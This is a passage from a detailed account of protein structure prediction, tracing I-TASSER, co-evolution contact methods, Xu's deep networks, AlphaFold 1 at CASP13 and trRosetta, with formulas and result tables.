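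Users did not always apply that threshold. *Design, structure prediction and molecular dynamics simulation of a fusion construct*, a malaria vaccine study, used the highest-scoring model for each of three proteins, with C-scores from −2.94 to −2.23. By Zhang's 2008 calibration, the expected TM-scores are only about 0.33 to 0.42. The highest score identifies the best of the five models, but all five may be wrong.

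Yang and Zhang (2015) describe, in *I-TASSER server*, changes they made in response to users' requests. The server remained popular long afterwards. Researchers used it in 2025 while designing a vaccine against parasitic worms (*In silico design of a multi-epitope pan vaccine targeting Schistosoma species*).

### The record from CASP7 to CASP13

| Round | Year | I-TASSER's rank among servers | Result or change in that round |
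|---|---|---|---|
| CASP7 | 2006 | 1 | Average score at least 5% above the next server |
| CASP8 | 2008 | 1 | Average GDT_TS of about 64 |
| CASP9 | 2010 | 2 | The laboratory's second program, QUARK, leads free modelling |
| CASP10 | 2012 | 1 | QUARK's models help to find distant templates |
| CASP11 | 2014 | 1 | QUARK becomes part of the I-TASSER pipeline |
| CASP12 | 2016 | 1 | The group adds predicted contacts to QUARK |
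| CASP13 | 2018 | 1 | Both programs use contacts predicted by deep learning |

The Zhang server's lead was often small. In the University of Reading's *CASP8 results TS1 123 targets*, its average GDT_TS was about two points higher than that of pro-sp3-TASSER, another descendant of TASSER.

QUARK assembles short fragments of up to 20 residues and does not need a template for the whole protein. In 2012, the group also began using it to improve template searches. In *Interplay of I-TASSER and QUARK for template-based and ab initio protein structure*, Zhang built a rough model with QUARK and then looked for templates with a similar shape. The search found distant relatives that sequence comparison might have missed.

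For CASP13, the group gave I-TASSER and QUARK a better source of restraints. *Deep-learning contact-map guided protein structure prediction in CASP13* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a new way of building larger MSAs, a set of predictors, including a deep neural network, that infer from the MSA which residues touch, and an energy term that favours models in which those residues are close. On 50 domains without a related template, contacts raised I-TASSER's average TM-score by 28% and QUARK's by 56%. For one domain, I-TASSER's score rose from 0.26 to 0.81. Contacts helped little when the target had few known relatives, and they could also make a model worse. The score for another domain, which had a good template, fell from 0.81 to 0.62.

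Croll, Sammito and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13*, ranked the laboratory's three entries first, third and fifth of 99 in template-based modelling, with AlphaFold fourth. A third of the score depended on how well each group estimated its own errors. Without that part, AlphaFold came first and Zhang second. The assessors defended including the error estimates, but thought that ambiguous instructions had probably hurt AlphaFold's.

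The Zhang group came second to AlphaFold in free modelling. It also came second over all 104 domains in CASP's *TS Analysis*, scoring 107.6 to AlphaFold's 120.4. These scores add up how many standard deviations each model lies above the average entry, so a good model counts for more where most groups do badly. On a plain average of GDT scores over 112 domains, the Zhang group was slightly ahead, at 64 to 63.

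### What steady refinement gained and what it hid

Zhang's group kept one pipeline working for more than a decade, added new ideas as they appeared, and gave biologists access to the result. But winning a round shows only that a program did better than its competitors. The Zhang server won several rounds during what *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019) describes as about ten years of relative stagnation in free modelling, before the rounds of 2014 and 2016.

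The usual scores also did not reflect errors in the models' local geometry. GDT_TS, for example, is based only on alpha carbons. When Croll and colleagues compared the angles along the chain and in the side chains, the Zhang entries ranked in the bottom fifth of all groups. In one of the server's models, 28% of the links between residues were twisted or flipped in ways almost never seen in real proteins. The simplified chain is a likely cause. Zhang had named it as a limitation in 2007 and was already working on an atomic version. The laboratory later added an all-atom refinement step, but the problem remained in 2018.

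The CASP13 results also suggest that the information fed into the simulation had become more important than the simulation. Without predicted contacts, I-TASSER's average TM-score over 121 domains was 0.624 and QUARK's was 0.577. With them, the two separately developed programs scored almost the same, at 0.674 and 0.673. Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to more accurate contacts, along with a careful balance between contacts, templates and the general energy terms.

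The group's neural network could have predicted distances between residues, but in 2018 it still predicted only whether two residues touched. I-TASSER had taken distances from templates since at least 2007, and *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* notes that QUARK did something similar. Jinbo Xu's group, working separately, predicted distances but turned them into structures with a much simpler program. AlQuraishi argued in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a blog post written just after the conference, that the two groups together knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold, but called this idea of what the combination would have achieved "highly speculative". Academic groups tended to guard their methods until each CASP was over, so nobody had combined the two approaches in time.

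## Co-evolution and deep learning in academic groups before 2018

The predicted contacts that raised the scores of I-TASSER and QUARK in 2018 came from research academic groups had been publishing since 2009. Physicists and biologists first worked out how to use the sequences of a protein family to predict which residues touch. Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago then made these predictions much more accurate with a deep neural network, and later moved from predicting contacts to distances. The first AlphaFold started from the same ideas.

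### Ten flat years in free modelling

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi plots the average GDT_TS of the best free-modelling group in each round. The curve is almost flat for about ten years before CASP10 (2012), begins to rise at CASP11 and climbs steeply at CASP12. Target difficulty varies between rounds, so the curve is only a rough guide.

Groups kept improving fragment assembly, but better search methods did little to improve predictions for larger proteins. Knowing a few contacts between parts of the chain that are far apart in sequence would have helped far more, because each contact rules out most of the shapes the chain could take. Kim, DiMaio and others in Baker's laboratory concluded in 2014 that one correct contact for every twelve residues is enough to model the overall fold, or ten contacts for a protein of 120 residues.

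Biologists had looked for such contacts in correlated mutations since at least 1987. According to *De Novo Structure Prediction of Globular Proteins Aided by Sequence Variation-Derived Contacts*, the idea was sound, but too many of the predicted contacts were false.

### Direct and indirect links

The simplest way to look for linked mutations is to take two columns of the MSA and calculate their mutual information:

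MI<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>a,b</sub> f<sub>ij</sub>(a,b) ln [ f<sub>ij</sub>(a,b) / (f<sub>i</sub>(a) f<sub>j</sub>(b)) ]

Here f<sub>i</sub>(a) is how often amino acid *a* occurs in column *i*, and f<sub>ij</sub>(a,b) is how often a sequence has *a* in column *i* and *b* in column *j*. If the columns vary independently, the result is 0. If each column contains two amino acids in equal shares and one column determines the other, the result is ln 2, about 0.69.

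Two positions in a protein can have high mutual information without being in contact. Suppose position A touches B, and B touches C, but A and C are far apart. A mutation at A favours a matching mutation at B, which favours one at C, so A and C also vary together. Weigt, White and colleagues (2009), in *Identification of direct residue contacts in protein-protein interaction by message passing*, add that many weak chains like this can produce a strong correlation between two positions even when neither has a strong direct link to any position. Mutual information is calculated from only two alignment columns at a time, so it cannot show that a third column explains the link between them.

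The remedy is to analyse all the positions together. As a simplification, suppose a single number describes each position, such as the size of its residue. The correlations between positions then form a square matrix, and the inverse of this matrix shows the direct links. If the entry for two positions is zero, their links to the other positions fully explain the correlation between them. For three positions, the result might look like this:

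| Pair | Correlation | Entry in the inverse matrix |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | −0.67 |
| B and C | 0.5 | −0.67 |
| A and C | 0.25 | 0 |

The A–C entry is proportional to r<sub>AB</sub> r<sub>BC</sub> − r<sub>AC</sub>, where r is the correlation between two positions. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0. The links through B explain the whole A–C correlation, so there is no sign of a direct link. If A and C had a correlation of 0.5, their entry would be −0.5, and the pair would be a good candidate for a contact.

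### Direct coupling analysis and EVfold

A real position holds one of 20 amino acids or a gap, which makes 21 states. Weigt and colleagues therefore borrowed a model from statistical physics that gives every possible sequence of length L a probability:

P(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>L</sub>) = (1/Z) exp [ Σ<sub>i&lt;j</sub> e<sub>ij</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>) + Σ<sub>i</sub> h<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>) ]

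The term h<sub>i</sub> is the preference of position *i* for each amino acid. The coupling e<sub>ij</sub> measures the direct link between positions *i* and *j*, as the extra preference for a particular combination of amino acids there. The model has to reproduce how often each amino acid and each pair of amino acids occurs at these positions across the family. Many models can do this, so the one used is the model that otherwise spreads probability as evenly as possible, which physicists call the maximum-entropy model.

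Fitting the couplings is difficult because Z is a sum over all possible sequences, and 100 positions allow 21<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>132</sup>, of them. Weigt and colleagues used an approximate method called message passing, which could handle only 60 to 70 positions at a time. They applied it to two bacterial proteins that bind to each other, using 2,546 pairs of sequences. Between the two proteins, 32 pairs of positions had high mutual information, but only nine of these had a strong direct coupling. The method, called direct coupling analysis, was used to find where two proteins meet before anyone used it to predict the structure of a single protein.

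Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011), in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, a paper on which Weigt was the last author, made the calculation 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. They assumed that the couplings are weak, which reduces the problem to a single matrix inversion:

e<sub>ij</sub>(a,b) = −(C<sup>−1</sup>)<sub>ij</sub>(a,b), where C<sub>ij</sub>(a,b) = f<sub>ij</sub>(a,b) − f<sub>i</sub>(a) f<sub>j</sub>(b)

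The calculation is the same as in the three-position example, except that each position now takes up 20 rows of the matrix, so a protein of 100 residues gives a matrix of 2,000 rows. Many combinations of amino acids never occur in a family, so the matrix would have no inverse without a correction. Morcos and colleagues therefore added artificial, evenly spread counts and gave them as much weight as the real data. They also gave less weight to sequences more than 80% identical, because close relatives share residues through common descent, whether or not those residues touch.

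They tested the method on 131 protein families, each with more than 1,000 sufficiently different sequences. On average, 84% of the 20 strongest couplings in a family were real contacts. Some apparent errors had a physical explanation. In one protein that forms a ring of seven copies, three of the top 20 pairs were far apart within a single copy but close where neighbouring copies meet.

*3D Protein Structure Predicted from Sequence* (Marks, Colwell and colleagues, 2011) tested whether such contacts were enough to fold a protein. It used them as distance restraints for 15 proteins of 48 to 258 residues, without templates or fragments from known structures. The models came within 2.7 to 5.1 Å of the measured structures over at least three quarters of each chain. That was accurate enough to show the fold of proteins much longer than those on which Rosetta had done best. The method became known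 as EVfold. The project brought Debora Marks at Harvard and Chris Sander at Memorial Sloan Kettering together with Andrea Pagnani and Riccardo Zecchina in Turin, who also co-wrote the Morcos paper. Sander had already worked on correlated mutations in 1994.

### PSICOV, GREMLIN and the shortage of sequences

David Jones's group at University College London published PSICOV in 2012. It also estimates the inverse matrix but pushes most of the entries to zero, because most pairs of residues in a protein do not touch. Kamisetty, Ovchinnikov and Baker described GREMLIN in 2013. As *Comparing co-evolution methods and their application to template-free protein structure prediction* explains, GREMLIN avoids the inversion and maximises a pseudo-likelihood instead. For each position, it calculates how well the model predicts the amino acid there from the rest of the sequence:

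P(a<sub>i</sub> | rest) = exp [ h<sub>i</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>) + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> e<sub>ij</sub>(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>) ] / Σ<sub>b</sub> exp [ h<sub>i</sub>(b) + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> e<sub>ij</sub>(b, a<sub>j</sub>) ]

The sum in the denominator has 21 terms instead of 21<sup>L</sup>, so a computer can calculate it exactly.

All these methods need many sequences, and the proteins in CASP's free-modelling category often have few known relatives. Jones's group tried to make up for this with machine learning. *MetaPSICOV* (Jones, Singh and colleagues, 2014) combined three co-evolution methods with other sequence features in a neural network, then used a second network to filter the results. The group's server had the best contact predictions at CASP11. *Accurate contact predictions using covariation techniques and machine learning* (Kosciolek and Jones, 2015) reports that 27% of its top-ranked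 long-range predictions were correct on 40 domains with a median of about 40 effectively different sequences. The score counts one prediction for every five residues, so a protein of 100 residues would have five or six correct contacts out of 20. The best result at CASP10 had been around 20% (*Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*).

Groups also began to feed predicted contacts into Rosetta and I-TASSER, and at CASP12 the new methods produced a large gain in free modelling. AlQuraishi estimates that the best group's average GDT_TS rose about as much between CASP11 and CASP12 as it did two years later, when DeepMind entered. The earlier gain attracted few headlines, although it started from a lower level and was arguably harder.

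### Xu's residual network

Direct coupling analysis treats each protein family separately, so it cannot use patterns that families share. Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a small graduate institute for computer science, trained a network on thousands of proteins of known structure to learn what contact maps generally look like. In *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016), the group treated the map as an image in which each pixel is a pair of residues. For each pixel, the network's input includes the coupling from CCMpred, a program that works much like GREMLIN, and its output is the probability that the two residues touch.

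The group adapted a design that had won image-recognition contests in 2015, called a residual network. Each block of layers calculates

X<sub>l+1</sub> = X<sub>l</sub> + f(X<sub>l</sub>)

where X<sub>l</sub> is the input to the block and f is a correction that the block learns to add. Because the input also passes through unchanged, researchers can train a network with dozens of layers. A layer combines each pixel only with its near neighbours, in a window of three by three or five by five. After 60 layers, however, the prediction for one pair of residues can depend on pairs at least 60 positions away in the map.

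This context helps because contacts occur in patterns. For example, two strands lying side by side produce a diagonal line of contacts. An isolated predicted contact is therefore suspect, while a gap in such a line is probably a contact that the couplings missed. MetaPSICOV's first network scored each pair separately, and its second could not fully correct the resulting errors.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on four sets of proteins. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked long-range predictions that were correct, again counting one prediction for every five residues. Long-range predictions concern pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart in the chain.

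| Proteins tested | EVfold | PSICOV | GREMLIN | MetaPSICOV | Xu's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 families, many of them large | 68 | 70 | 76 | 87 | 96 |
| 105 CASP11 proteins | 33 | 33 | 40 | 54 | 77 |
| 76 hard proteins from CAMEO | 22 | 23 | 26 | 42 | 65 |
| 398 membrane proteins | 37 | 34 | 45 | 55 | 73 |

CAMEO is an automatic weekly blind test. The network's lead was smallest for the large families, where the older methods already had plenty of sequences. The CASP11 figures are not comparable with MetaPSICOV's official 27%, because the 105 proteins include many easier ones. Wang and colleagues could get the right fold for 44 of the 105 by copying a template from their training set.

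Removing the CCMpred couplings lowered the accuracy of the highest-ranked predictions by about 15 percentage points. Reducing the network from 60 layers to 30 lowered it by about three points, and reducing it to nine lowered it by about ten. A version trained without any membrane proteins did almost as well on them, so the network could not have simply memorised them.

More accurate contacts also gave better structures. The group passed its predictions to CNS, a program that experimenters use to build structures from measured restraints, and got the right fold for 203 of 579 proteins, compared with 79 using MetaPSICOV's contacts. In CAMEO's blind test, one target had a relative in the PDB that shared 35% of its residues but had a different shape. Other servers used the relative as a template and got the fold wrong. Xu's server, which used only predicted contacts, came within 4.2 Å of the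 measured structure.

The US National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation funded the five-author paper, with additional support from the chipmaker Nvidia. The group trained its network on 6,767 proteins. It wanted to try hundreds of layers, but its graphics card's 12 gigabytes of memory limited the network to about 100. More layers would have required rewriting the training program to run on several cards.

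### From contacts to distances

A contact map treats two residues 9 Å apart the same as two residues 40 Å apart, since neither pair is in contact. Distances carry more information and constrain one another. If residue A is 5 Å from residue B, and B is 5 Å from residue C, A and C can be at most 10 Å apart. Wang and colleagues had already noted in 2016 that their network could predict distances, and several groups had tried to predict them with other methods but had little success in building structures.

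Xu (2018) followed up the idea in a preprint, *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning*, a few weeks before the CASP13 results came out. The new network sorted the distance between two residues into one of 25 bins, with one for less than 4 Å, one for more than 16 Å, and about 23 half-ångström steps in between. Adding up the probabilities of the bins below 8 Å gave a contact prediction. This was slightly better than the prediction of a network trained only on contacts, so learning the harder task of predicting distances had evidently helped with predicting contacts.

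To build a model, Xu took the average predicted distance for each pair and allowed CNS to vary it by one standard deviation in either direction. CNS used thousands of these ranges together, so a few wrong ones did less damage than a few wrong contacts would. The method did not need fragments or a long folding simulation. On 37 hard targets from CASP12, it found the right fold for 21, while the best groups in that round, Baker's and Zhang's, each found it for 11. The average TM-score of Xu's first-choice models was 0.47, compared with 0.35 when Xu used contacts instead. Folding all 37 targets took about four hours on a computer with 20 processors, not counting the time to prepare the inputs.

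Xu made this comparison two years after CASP12 but used only training proteins and sequence databases from before that round. The early blind results from CASP13 were also promising but covered few proteins. Of the three hardest targets whose structures were already public, two of Xu's servers each found the right fold for a different one, and no other automatic server found the right fold for any of the three. This comparison excluded AlphaFold, which had not entered as an automatic server. AlQuraishi recalls that some researchers expected Xu's approach to win CASP13.

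Reducing each prediction to a range discarded information. Suppose the network predicts that a distance is equally likely to be 6 Å or 14 Å. The average is 10 Å and the standard deviation is 4 Å, so CNS allows anything from 6 to 14 Å, including 10 Å, which the network predicted was unlikely. AlphaFold 1 kept the whole distribution. Its team appears to have arrived at distance prediction independently.

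### RGN and NEMO

Two other academic projects tried to remove the separate folding program. Xu's network learned to predict distances, and CNS then built the structure by fixed rules. The two projects instead trained their systems end to end, using the error in the final 3D structure to adjust every stage. AlQuraishi's recurrent geometric network, or RGN, produces the coordinates directly. NEMO, by John Ingraham, Adam Riesselman, Sander and Marks, learns an energy function for each protein and simulates folding under it. Training passes the final error back through a few hundred steps of the simulation.

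RGN did poorly at CASP13. AlQuraishi thinks the main reason was its input, a profile of how often each amino acid occurs at each position, which does not show which positions change together. Sequence databases had grown since CASP12, and even unchanged co-evolution methods were doing better, which put RGN further behind.

RGN's models also had poor local geometry, because its training rewarded correct distances across the whole structure but did not prevent physically impossible angles along the chain. CASP's computers rejected the raw predictions, so AlQuraishi ran them through a Rosetta program that repairs local geometry, which affected their accuracy. He also had no time to retrain the network on newer data, though this probably mattered less. On one target, RGN got the overall arrangement right but scored a GDT_TS of only 34.

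NEMO did not enter CASP13. AlQuraishi judged that it was not competitive with the leading methods either, at least partly because it too ignored co-evolution. These results therefore did not show that end-to-end training was a bad idea, and DeepMind later combined it with multiple sequence alignments in AlphaFold 2.

### David Jones's advice to DeepMind

DeepMind learned of the co-evolution research partly from Jones, who had done some of it. In *Episode 1, Predicting protein structure*, a podcast made after CASP14, he told the journalist Vivien Marx that DeepMind was already considering the problem when it approached him. They had a long conversation about the field before he signed a contract as a temporary consultant on the first AlphaFold. Much of the work was exploring whether DeepMind could achieve anything in the area, which was not clear at the start.

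By Jones's account, DeepMind's staff did not know about the recent work on co-evolution and had somewhat outdated ideas about protein structure, but their machine learning was well ahead of anything Jones had seen in bioinformatics. Jones told them that academic groups were short of computing power and that someone with more could probably take the approach much further. Jones later thought this was an underestimate of how much the newer machine learning would add.

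This is one participant's recollection, but Jones is also a co-author of the 2020 *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 1. Jones did not help develop AlphaFold 2 and told Marx he wished he had watched that team at work. The biologist Janet Thornton, who had supervised Jones's doctorate, remembered that DeepMind's staff visited during the consultancy and wanted to know only what biologists would do with the structures if DeepMind could predict them.

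The methods Jones told DeepMind about were already published, so his advice probably saved the company time rather than revealing anything secret. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, Xu later said that DeepMind's 2018 approach was broadly similar to that of other teams using AI.

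## AlphaFold 1 at CASP13 in 2018

DeepMind's first CASP entry, listed under the group name A7D, won free modelling by a wide margin. Its ideas overlapped heavily with published academic work, but its network was much deeper. It also used a very simple method of folding the chain, which the team adopted only halfway through the round.

### The choice of problem and the team

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016, a film crew recorded Hassabis telling David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, "we can solve protein folding" (Fortune, 2020). In an interview for Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, Hassabis recalled feeling that it was time to "tackle something really hard in science". The team's slides for the CASP13 meeting, *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning* (Evans, Jumper and colleagues), give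 the more practical reason that the problem has "clear goals and rich data". CASP provided the goal and the PDB provided much of the data, both free of charge.

Andrew Senior led the team. AlQuraishi put it at about ten researchers, roughly as many as wrote the Zhang group's paper on CASP11. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the main account of the system, credits eleven people with designing and building it, one more with software engineering, and four with managing the project. Jumper told the New Statesman (2020) that when he joined in 2017, only one other member had a "bio background" and the rest were physicists and computer scientists.

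### From the alignment to a distribution of distances

Like the academic programs, AlphaFold 1 starts by searching for proteins related to the target and building an MSA. It then fits a co-evolution model similar to CCMpred's. CCMpred reduces the link between two positions to one number, but AlphaFold's network also receives the 484 numbers used to calculate it, along with the usual profile of which amino acids occur at each position.

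The network is a residual network of the kind Xu's group had used, and has 220 blocks of several layers each. Its filters are "dilated", so the nine pixels each filter combines can be spaced apart. The spacing is one, two, four and eight pixels in successive blocks, which lets information cross the map in fewer steps.

DeepMind cut each distance map into windows of 64 by 64 pixels instead of giving the network the whole map at once. Each window covered the distances between two stretches of 64 residues. This kept memory use constant however long the protein was, whereas memory limits had kept Xu's group to about 100 layers. By shifting the windows at random, the team could also draw thousands of different training examples from one protein, and it had 29,427 protein domains to use. For a new target, the program averaged the predictions from many overlapping windows and from four separately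 trained networks.

For every pair of residues, the network predicts the distance between their beta carbons, the first atoms of the side chains, as a probability for each of 64 bins between 2 and 22 Å. A related network predicts the torsion angles of each residue in the same way.

### From probabilities to a shape

The program next converts the probabilities into a potential, a score that is low when a shape agrees with the predictions:

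V = −Σ<sub>i&lt;j</sub> ln P(d<sub>ij</sub> | sequence, MSA) + Σ<sub>i&lt;j</sub> ln P(d<sub>ij</sub> | reference)

Here d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between residues *i* and *j* in the shape being tested. The first probability comes from the main network, and the second from a small network that estimates how common a distance is in proteins generally. The small network's only inputs are the two positions, the length of the chain, and whether a residue is glycine, which has no beta carbon.

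As an example with invented numbers, suppose the main network predicts that a pair of residues is equally likely to be 6 or 14 Å apart.

| Distance | P from the main network | P from the reference | Contribution without the reference | Contribution to V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Å | 0.10 | 0.005 | 2.30 | −3.00 |
| 10 Å | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.61 | 0.69 |
| 14 Å | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.30 | −1.61 |

Without the reference, the potential is equal at 6 and 14 Å. Few pairs in any protein are as close as 6 Å, so a prediction of 6 Å is more informative about this particular pair, and the corrected potential is lower there than at 14 Å. The potential also keeps a barrier at 10 Å, a distance that Xu's ranges would have allowed.

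The formula has the same form as the pair term in Rosetta's 1997 score. Rosetta's probabilities depended only on the types of the two residues, so two leucines had the same preferred distances in every protein. AlphaFold's probabilities were specific to each pair of residues in a given protein and incorporated evidence from related proteins.

To fold the chain, the program fits a smooth curve through each pair's values, so that the potential has a slope everywhere. It adds a term for the predicted torsion angles and a Rosetta term that penalises overlapping atoms. It then uses gradient descent, changing all the torsion angles at once in small steps in the direction that lowers the total. In the example, the potential pulls a pair 9 Å apart towards 6 Å, and a pair 12 Å apart towards 14 Å. A protein of 155 residues has 11,935 pairs, and turning one bond near the middle of the chain changes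 thousands of distances, so the other pairs usually determine which of the two distances a pair ends up near.

One descent takes around a thousand steps and can end in a poor local minimum. At CASP13, the team ran 5,000 descents for each chain. Most started from one of the 20 best shapes found so far, with random noise added to its angles. Rosetta then added the side chains.

Senior and colleagues later tested the effect of removing parts of the potential on 377 proteins. Without the distance term, the average TM-score fell from about 0.64 to 0.27. Merging the 64 distance bins did not reduce accuracy until fewer than six remained, so folding needed several levels of distance but not a very fine scale. Removing the reference correction lowered accuracy only slightly, which is surprising because the slides at the meeting had stressed it and AlQuraishi had left thinking it made a large difference.

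### The switch halfway through the round

*De novo structure prediction with deep-learning based scoring*, the meeting abstract by Evans, Jumper and colleagues, describes two variants that DeepMind developed before it used gradient descent. Both used fragment assembly, much as Rosetta did, but the fragments came from a neural network trained to generate plausible ones rather than from the PDB. The program inserted them by simulated annealing, the gradual lowering of temperature that Rosetta had used in 1997. One variant scored the shapes with predicted distances, and the other with a network trained to estimate a model's GDT_TS directly. Both had to predict where a long chain divides into domains, fold each domain separately, and join the results.

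Up to target T0975, all of DeepMind's predictions came from these two variants. From then on, its first-choice model came from gradient descent on the whole chain. The team found out only midway through CASP that this simpler method worked, and the slides list this late discovery under "What went wrong".

Senior and colleagues afterwards ran gradient descent on the earlier targets too. Across all 104 domains, it beat fragment assembly on average in every difficulty category. The team had introduced newly trained distance networks at the same time as gradient descent, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the search method. Fragment assembly still did better on some targets, including T0980s1. In a companion paper, *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, Senior, Evans and colleagues claim only that gradient descent is "on-par" with searches that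 need more computation.

Even parity mattered, because Baker's laboratory had named the search as the main obstacle in 2009. Rosetta's energy landscape is rugged and meant to hold for any protein. AlphaFold builds a new landscape for each target, averaged over thousands of predictions and smooth enough to descend directly. AlQuraishi points out that its lowest point corresponds to the average fold of the protein's family. The landscape is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a single mutation, and it isn't a physical energy.

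### The results on hard targets

CASP13 had 31 free-modelling domains and 12 on the border between free and template-based modelling. The runner-up in the table is Zhang's group. The values in the first two rows are sums of standard deviations above the average entry.

| Measure | AlphaFold | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Summed score, 31 free-modelling domains | 52.8 | 36.6 |
| Summed score, all 43 domains | 68.3 | 48.2 |
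| Domains of the 43 with a TM-score of at least 0.7 | 24 | 14 |

AlphaFold averaged about 1.6 standard deviations above the field on the 43 domains, and Zhang's group about 1.1. AlphaFold's models reached a GDT_TS of 70 on only 11 of the domains and averaged 61.4, which is enough for the overall arrangement of a protein but not for its atomic detail. Senior and colleagues themselves warned against relying on the models for a detailed understanding of hard structures.

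The assessors also inspected the models by eye and found that AlphaFold had nearly twice as many best models as the next group, but it did not lead on every target. Abriata and Dal Peraro, in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, list six targets for which a group outside the top five supplied the only best model. Jones's group did so for T1010, and Baker's for T0975. The list also includes T0998, which AlQuraishi cites as a case where methods based on co-evolution did badly for lack of related sequences.

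The whole field had also improved. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that the precision of the best contact predictions on free-modelling targets rose from 47% at CASP12 to 70% at CASP13, with several groups close together. For a dozen hard domains, many groups predicted the backbone at near-atomic resolution. The assessors' paper, *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13* (2019), adds that every hard domain had at least one model with roughly the right fold, which was probably a first for CASP.

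### How large the advance was

AlQuraishi tried to measure AlphaFold's result in rounds of ordinary progress. He defined one round as the average gain per round in the best group's mean GDT_TS between CASP10 and CASP12. On that scale, AlphaFold improved on the best CASP12 result by about 1.8 rounds, while Zhang's server, second in the comparison, advanced by almost exactly one. DeepMind therefore added a little under one round, or about two years, to the general trend.

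In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi asked readers to take these units with "a mountainful of salt", since they rest on very few rounds. The baseline is the weakest part. It averages two steps, and the first, from CASP10 to CASP11, was small. AlQuraishi thought the second was roughly as large as AlphaFold's 1.8. If so, and the two steps average 1, the first was only about 0.2. Measured against that second step instead of the average, AlphaFold's advance was about normal in size, though it began from a higher level.

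He also worried that free-modelling targets vary in difficulty from round to round. That is probably a minor problem here, because Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only very small differences in average difficulty across CASP11, CASP12 and CASP13. His objection to GDT_TS itself is more serious. GDT_TS measures how well a model matches the overall course of the chain, and on GDT_HA, a version with tighter distance limits, even AlphaFold remained far from a solution. Both scores average over the whole protein, so a model can score well despite errors in the pocket where a drug would bind.

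AlQuraishi thought that, if the faster trend continued, the overall fold might count as solved in two more rounds. DeepMind needed one.

### Precedents and additions

| Part of AlphaFold 1 | Academic precedent | What DeepMind added |
|---|---|---|
| Co-evolution inputs | GREMLIN, CCMpred and similar models | Little |
| Residual network | Xu's contact network of 2016 | Far more layers, trained on small windows |
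| Distance prediction | Xu's network of 2018, developed independently | Use of the whole distribution in folding |
| Potential for one protein | A 2012 method from Xu's group | Enough accuracy to fold a chain with it |
| Reference correction | Rosetta in 1997, and later statistical energies | A reference learned by a network |
| Search | Fragment assembly, or CNS with distance ranges | Repeated gradient descent on the whole chain |
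| Overlaps and side chains | Rosetta | Nothing |

The table leaves out dilated filters because accounts of them conflict. AlQuraishi lists them among the techniques that nobody had yet applied to protein structure. But Yang, Anishchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using predicted interresidue orientations*, say that all three leading groups at CASP13, including Zhang's and Xu's, used them. The system's clearest novelty is its middle step, which turns a full set of predicted distributions into a potential that a standard optimiser can minimise. Few of the other parts would have surprised a specialist in 2018.

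### What DeepMind disclosed, and trRosetta

At the meeting in December 2018, DeepMind explained the main steps and promised a detailed paper. It had no plans to release the code or open a public server. AlQuraishi nevertheless found the team forthcoming and apparently keen for others to build on the work.

The paper appeared in *Nature* on 15 January 2020, more than 13 months after the meeting. By then DeepMind had changed its mind about the code. It released the networks that predict distances and angles, with their trained weights and the prepared inputs for the CASP13 targets, for research and non-commercial use. The release did not include the folding stage. Eleven of the authors had filed provisional patent applications.

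Jianyi Yang of Nankai University, Ivan Anishchenko of Baker's laboratory and their colleagues built trRosetta from what the CASP13 groups had disclosed, without waiting for DeepMind to publish. They cited the conference abstract for AlphaFold. Their public server opened on 1 August 2019, eight months after the meeting, according to the Yang Lab's *trRosetta News*. Their paper came out 13 days before DeepMind's, with all the code.

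trRosetta predicts distance distributions and minimises a potential derived from them, as AlphaFold does. It also predicts how each pair of residues is oriented, since two residues 8 Å apart may face each other or point away. Five angles and one distance fix the relative position of their backbones completely. Rosetta then folds the chain by minimisation, using these predictions together with its own energy terms.

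On the 31 free-modelling domains of CASP13, trRosetta's average TM-score was 0.625, compared with 0.587 for AlphaFold and 0.491 for Zhang's server. A basic version of trRosetta that used only distances scored 0.537. Better handling of the MSAs and a deeper network raised this to 0.592, and adding orientations raised it to 0.625. Yang and colleagues stress that this was not a blind test. They trained only on structures from before CASP13 but had newer and larger sequence databases, which probably gave trRosetta an advantage.

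Each of trRosetta's five networks took about nine days to train on a single graphics card, while each of AlphaFold's four took about five days on eight cards. The final training runs therefore took roughly 45 card-days for trRosetta and 160 for AlphaFold, ignoring differences between the cards and excluding earlier experiments. Yang and colleagues noted their laboratory's "relative lack of expertise with deep learning" and credited the earlier groups' experience and free software packages such as TensorFlow, which Google had developed and DeepMind had used for AlphaFold.

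## AlphaFold 2 at CASP14 in 2020

DeepMind's team was already building AlphaFold 2 when the company explained AlphaFold 1 to its competitors in December 2018. The two systems have little in common except the task and the public data. AlphaFold 2 takes the aligned sequences themselves as input, whereas AlphaFold 1 relied mainly on statistics about them. It also produces atom positions without a separate folding stage.

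### Setting aside a winning design

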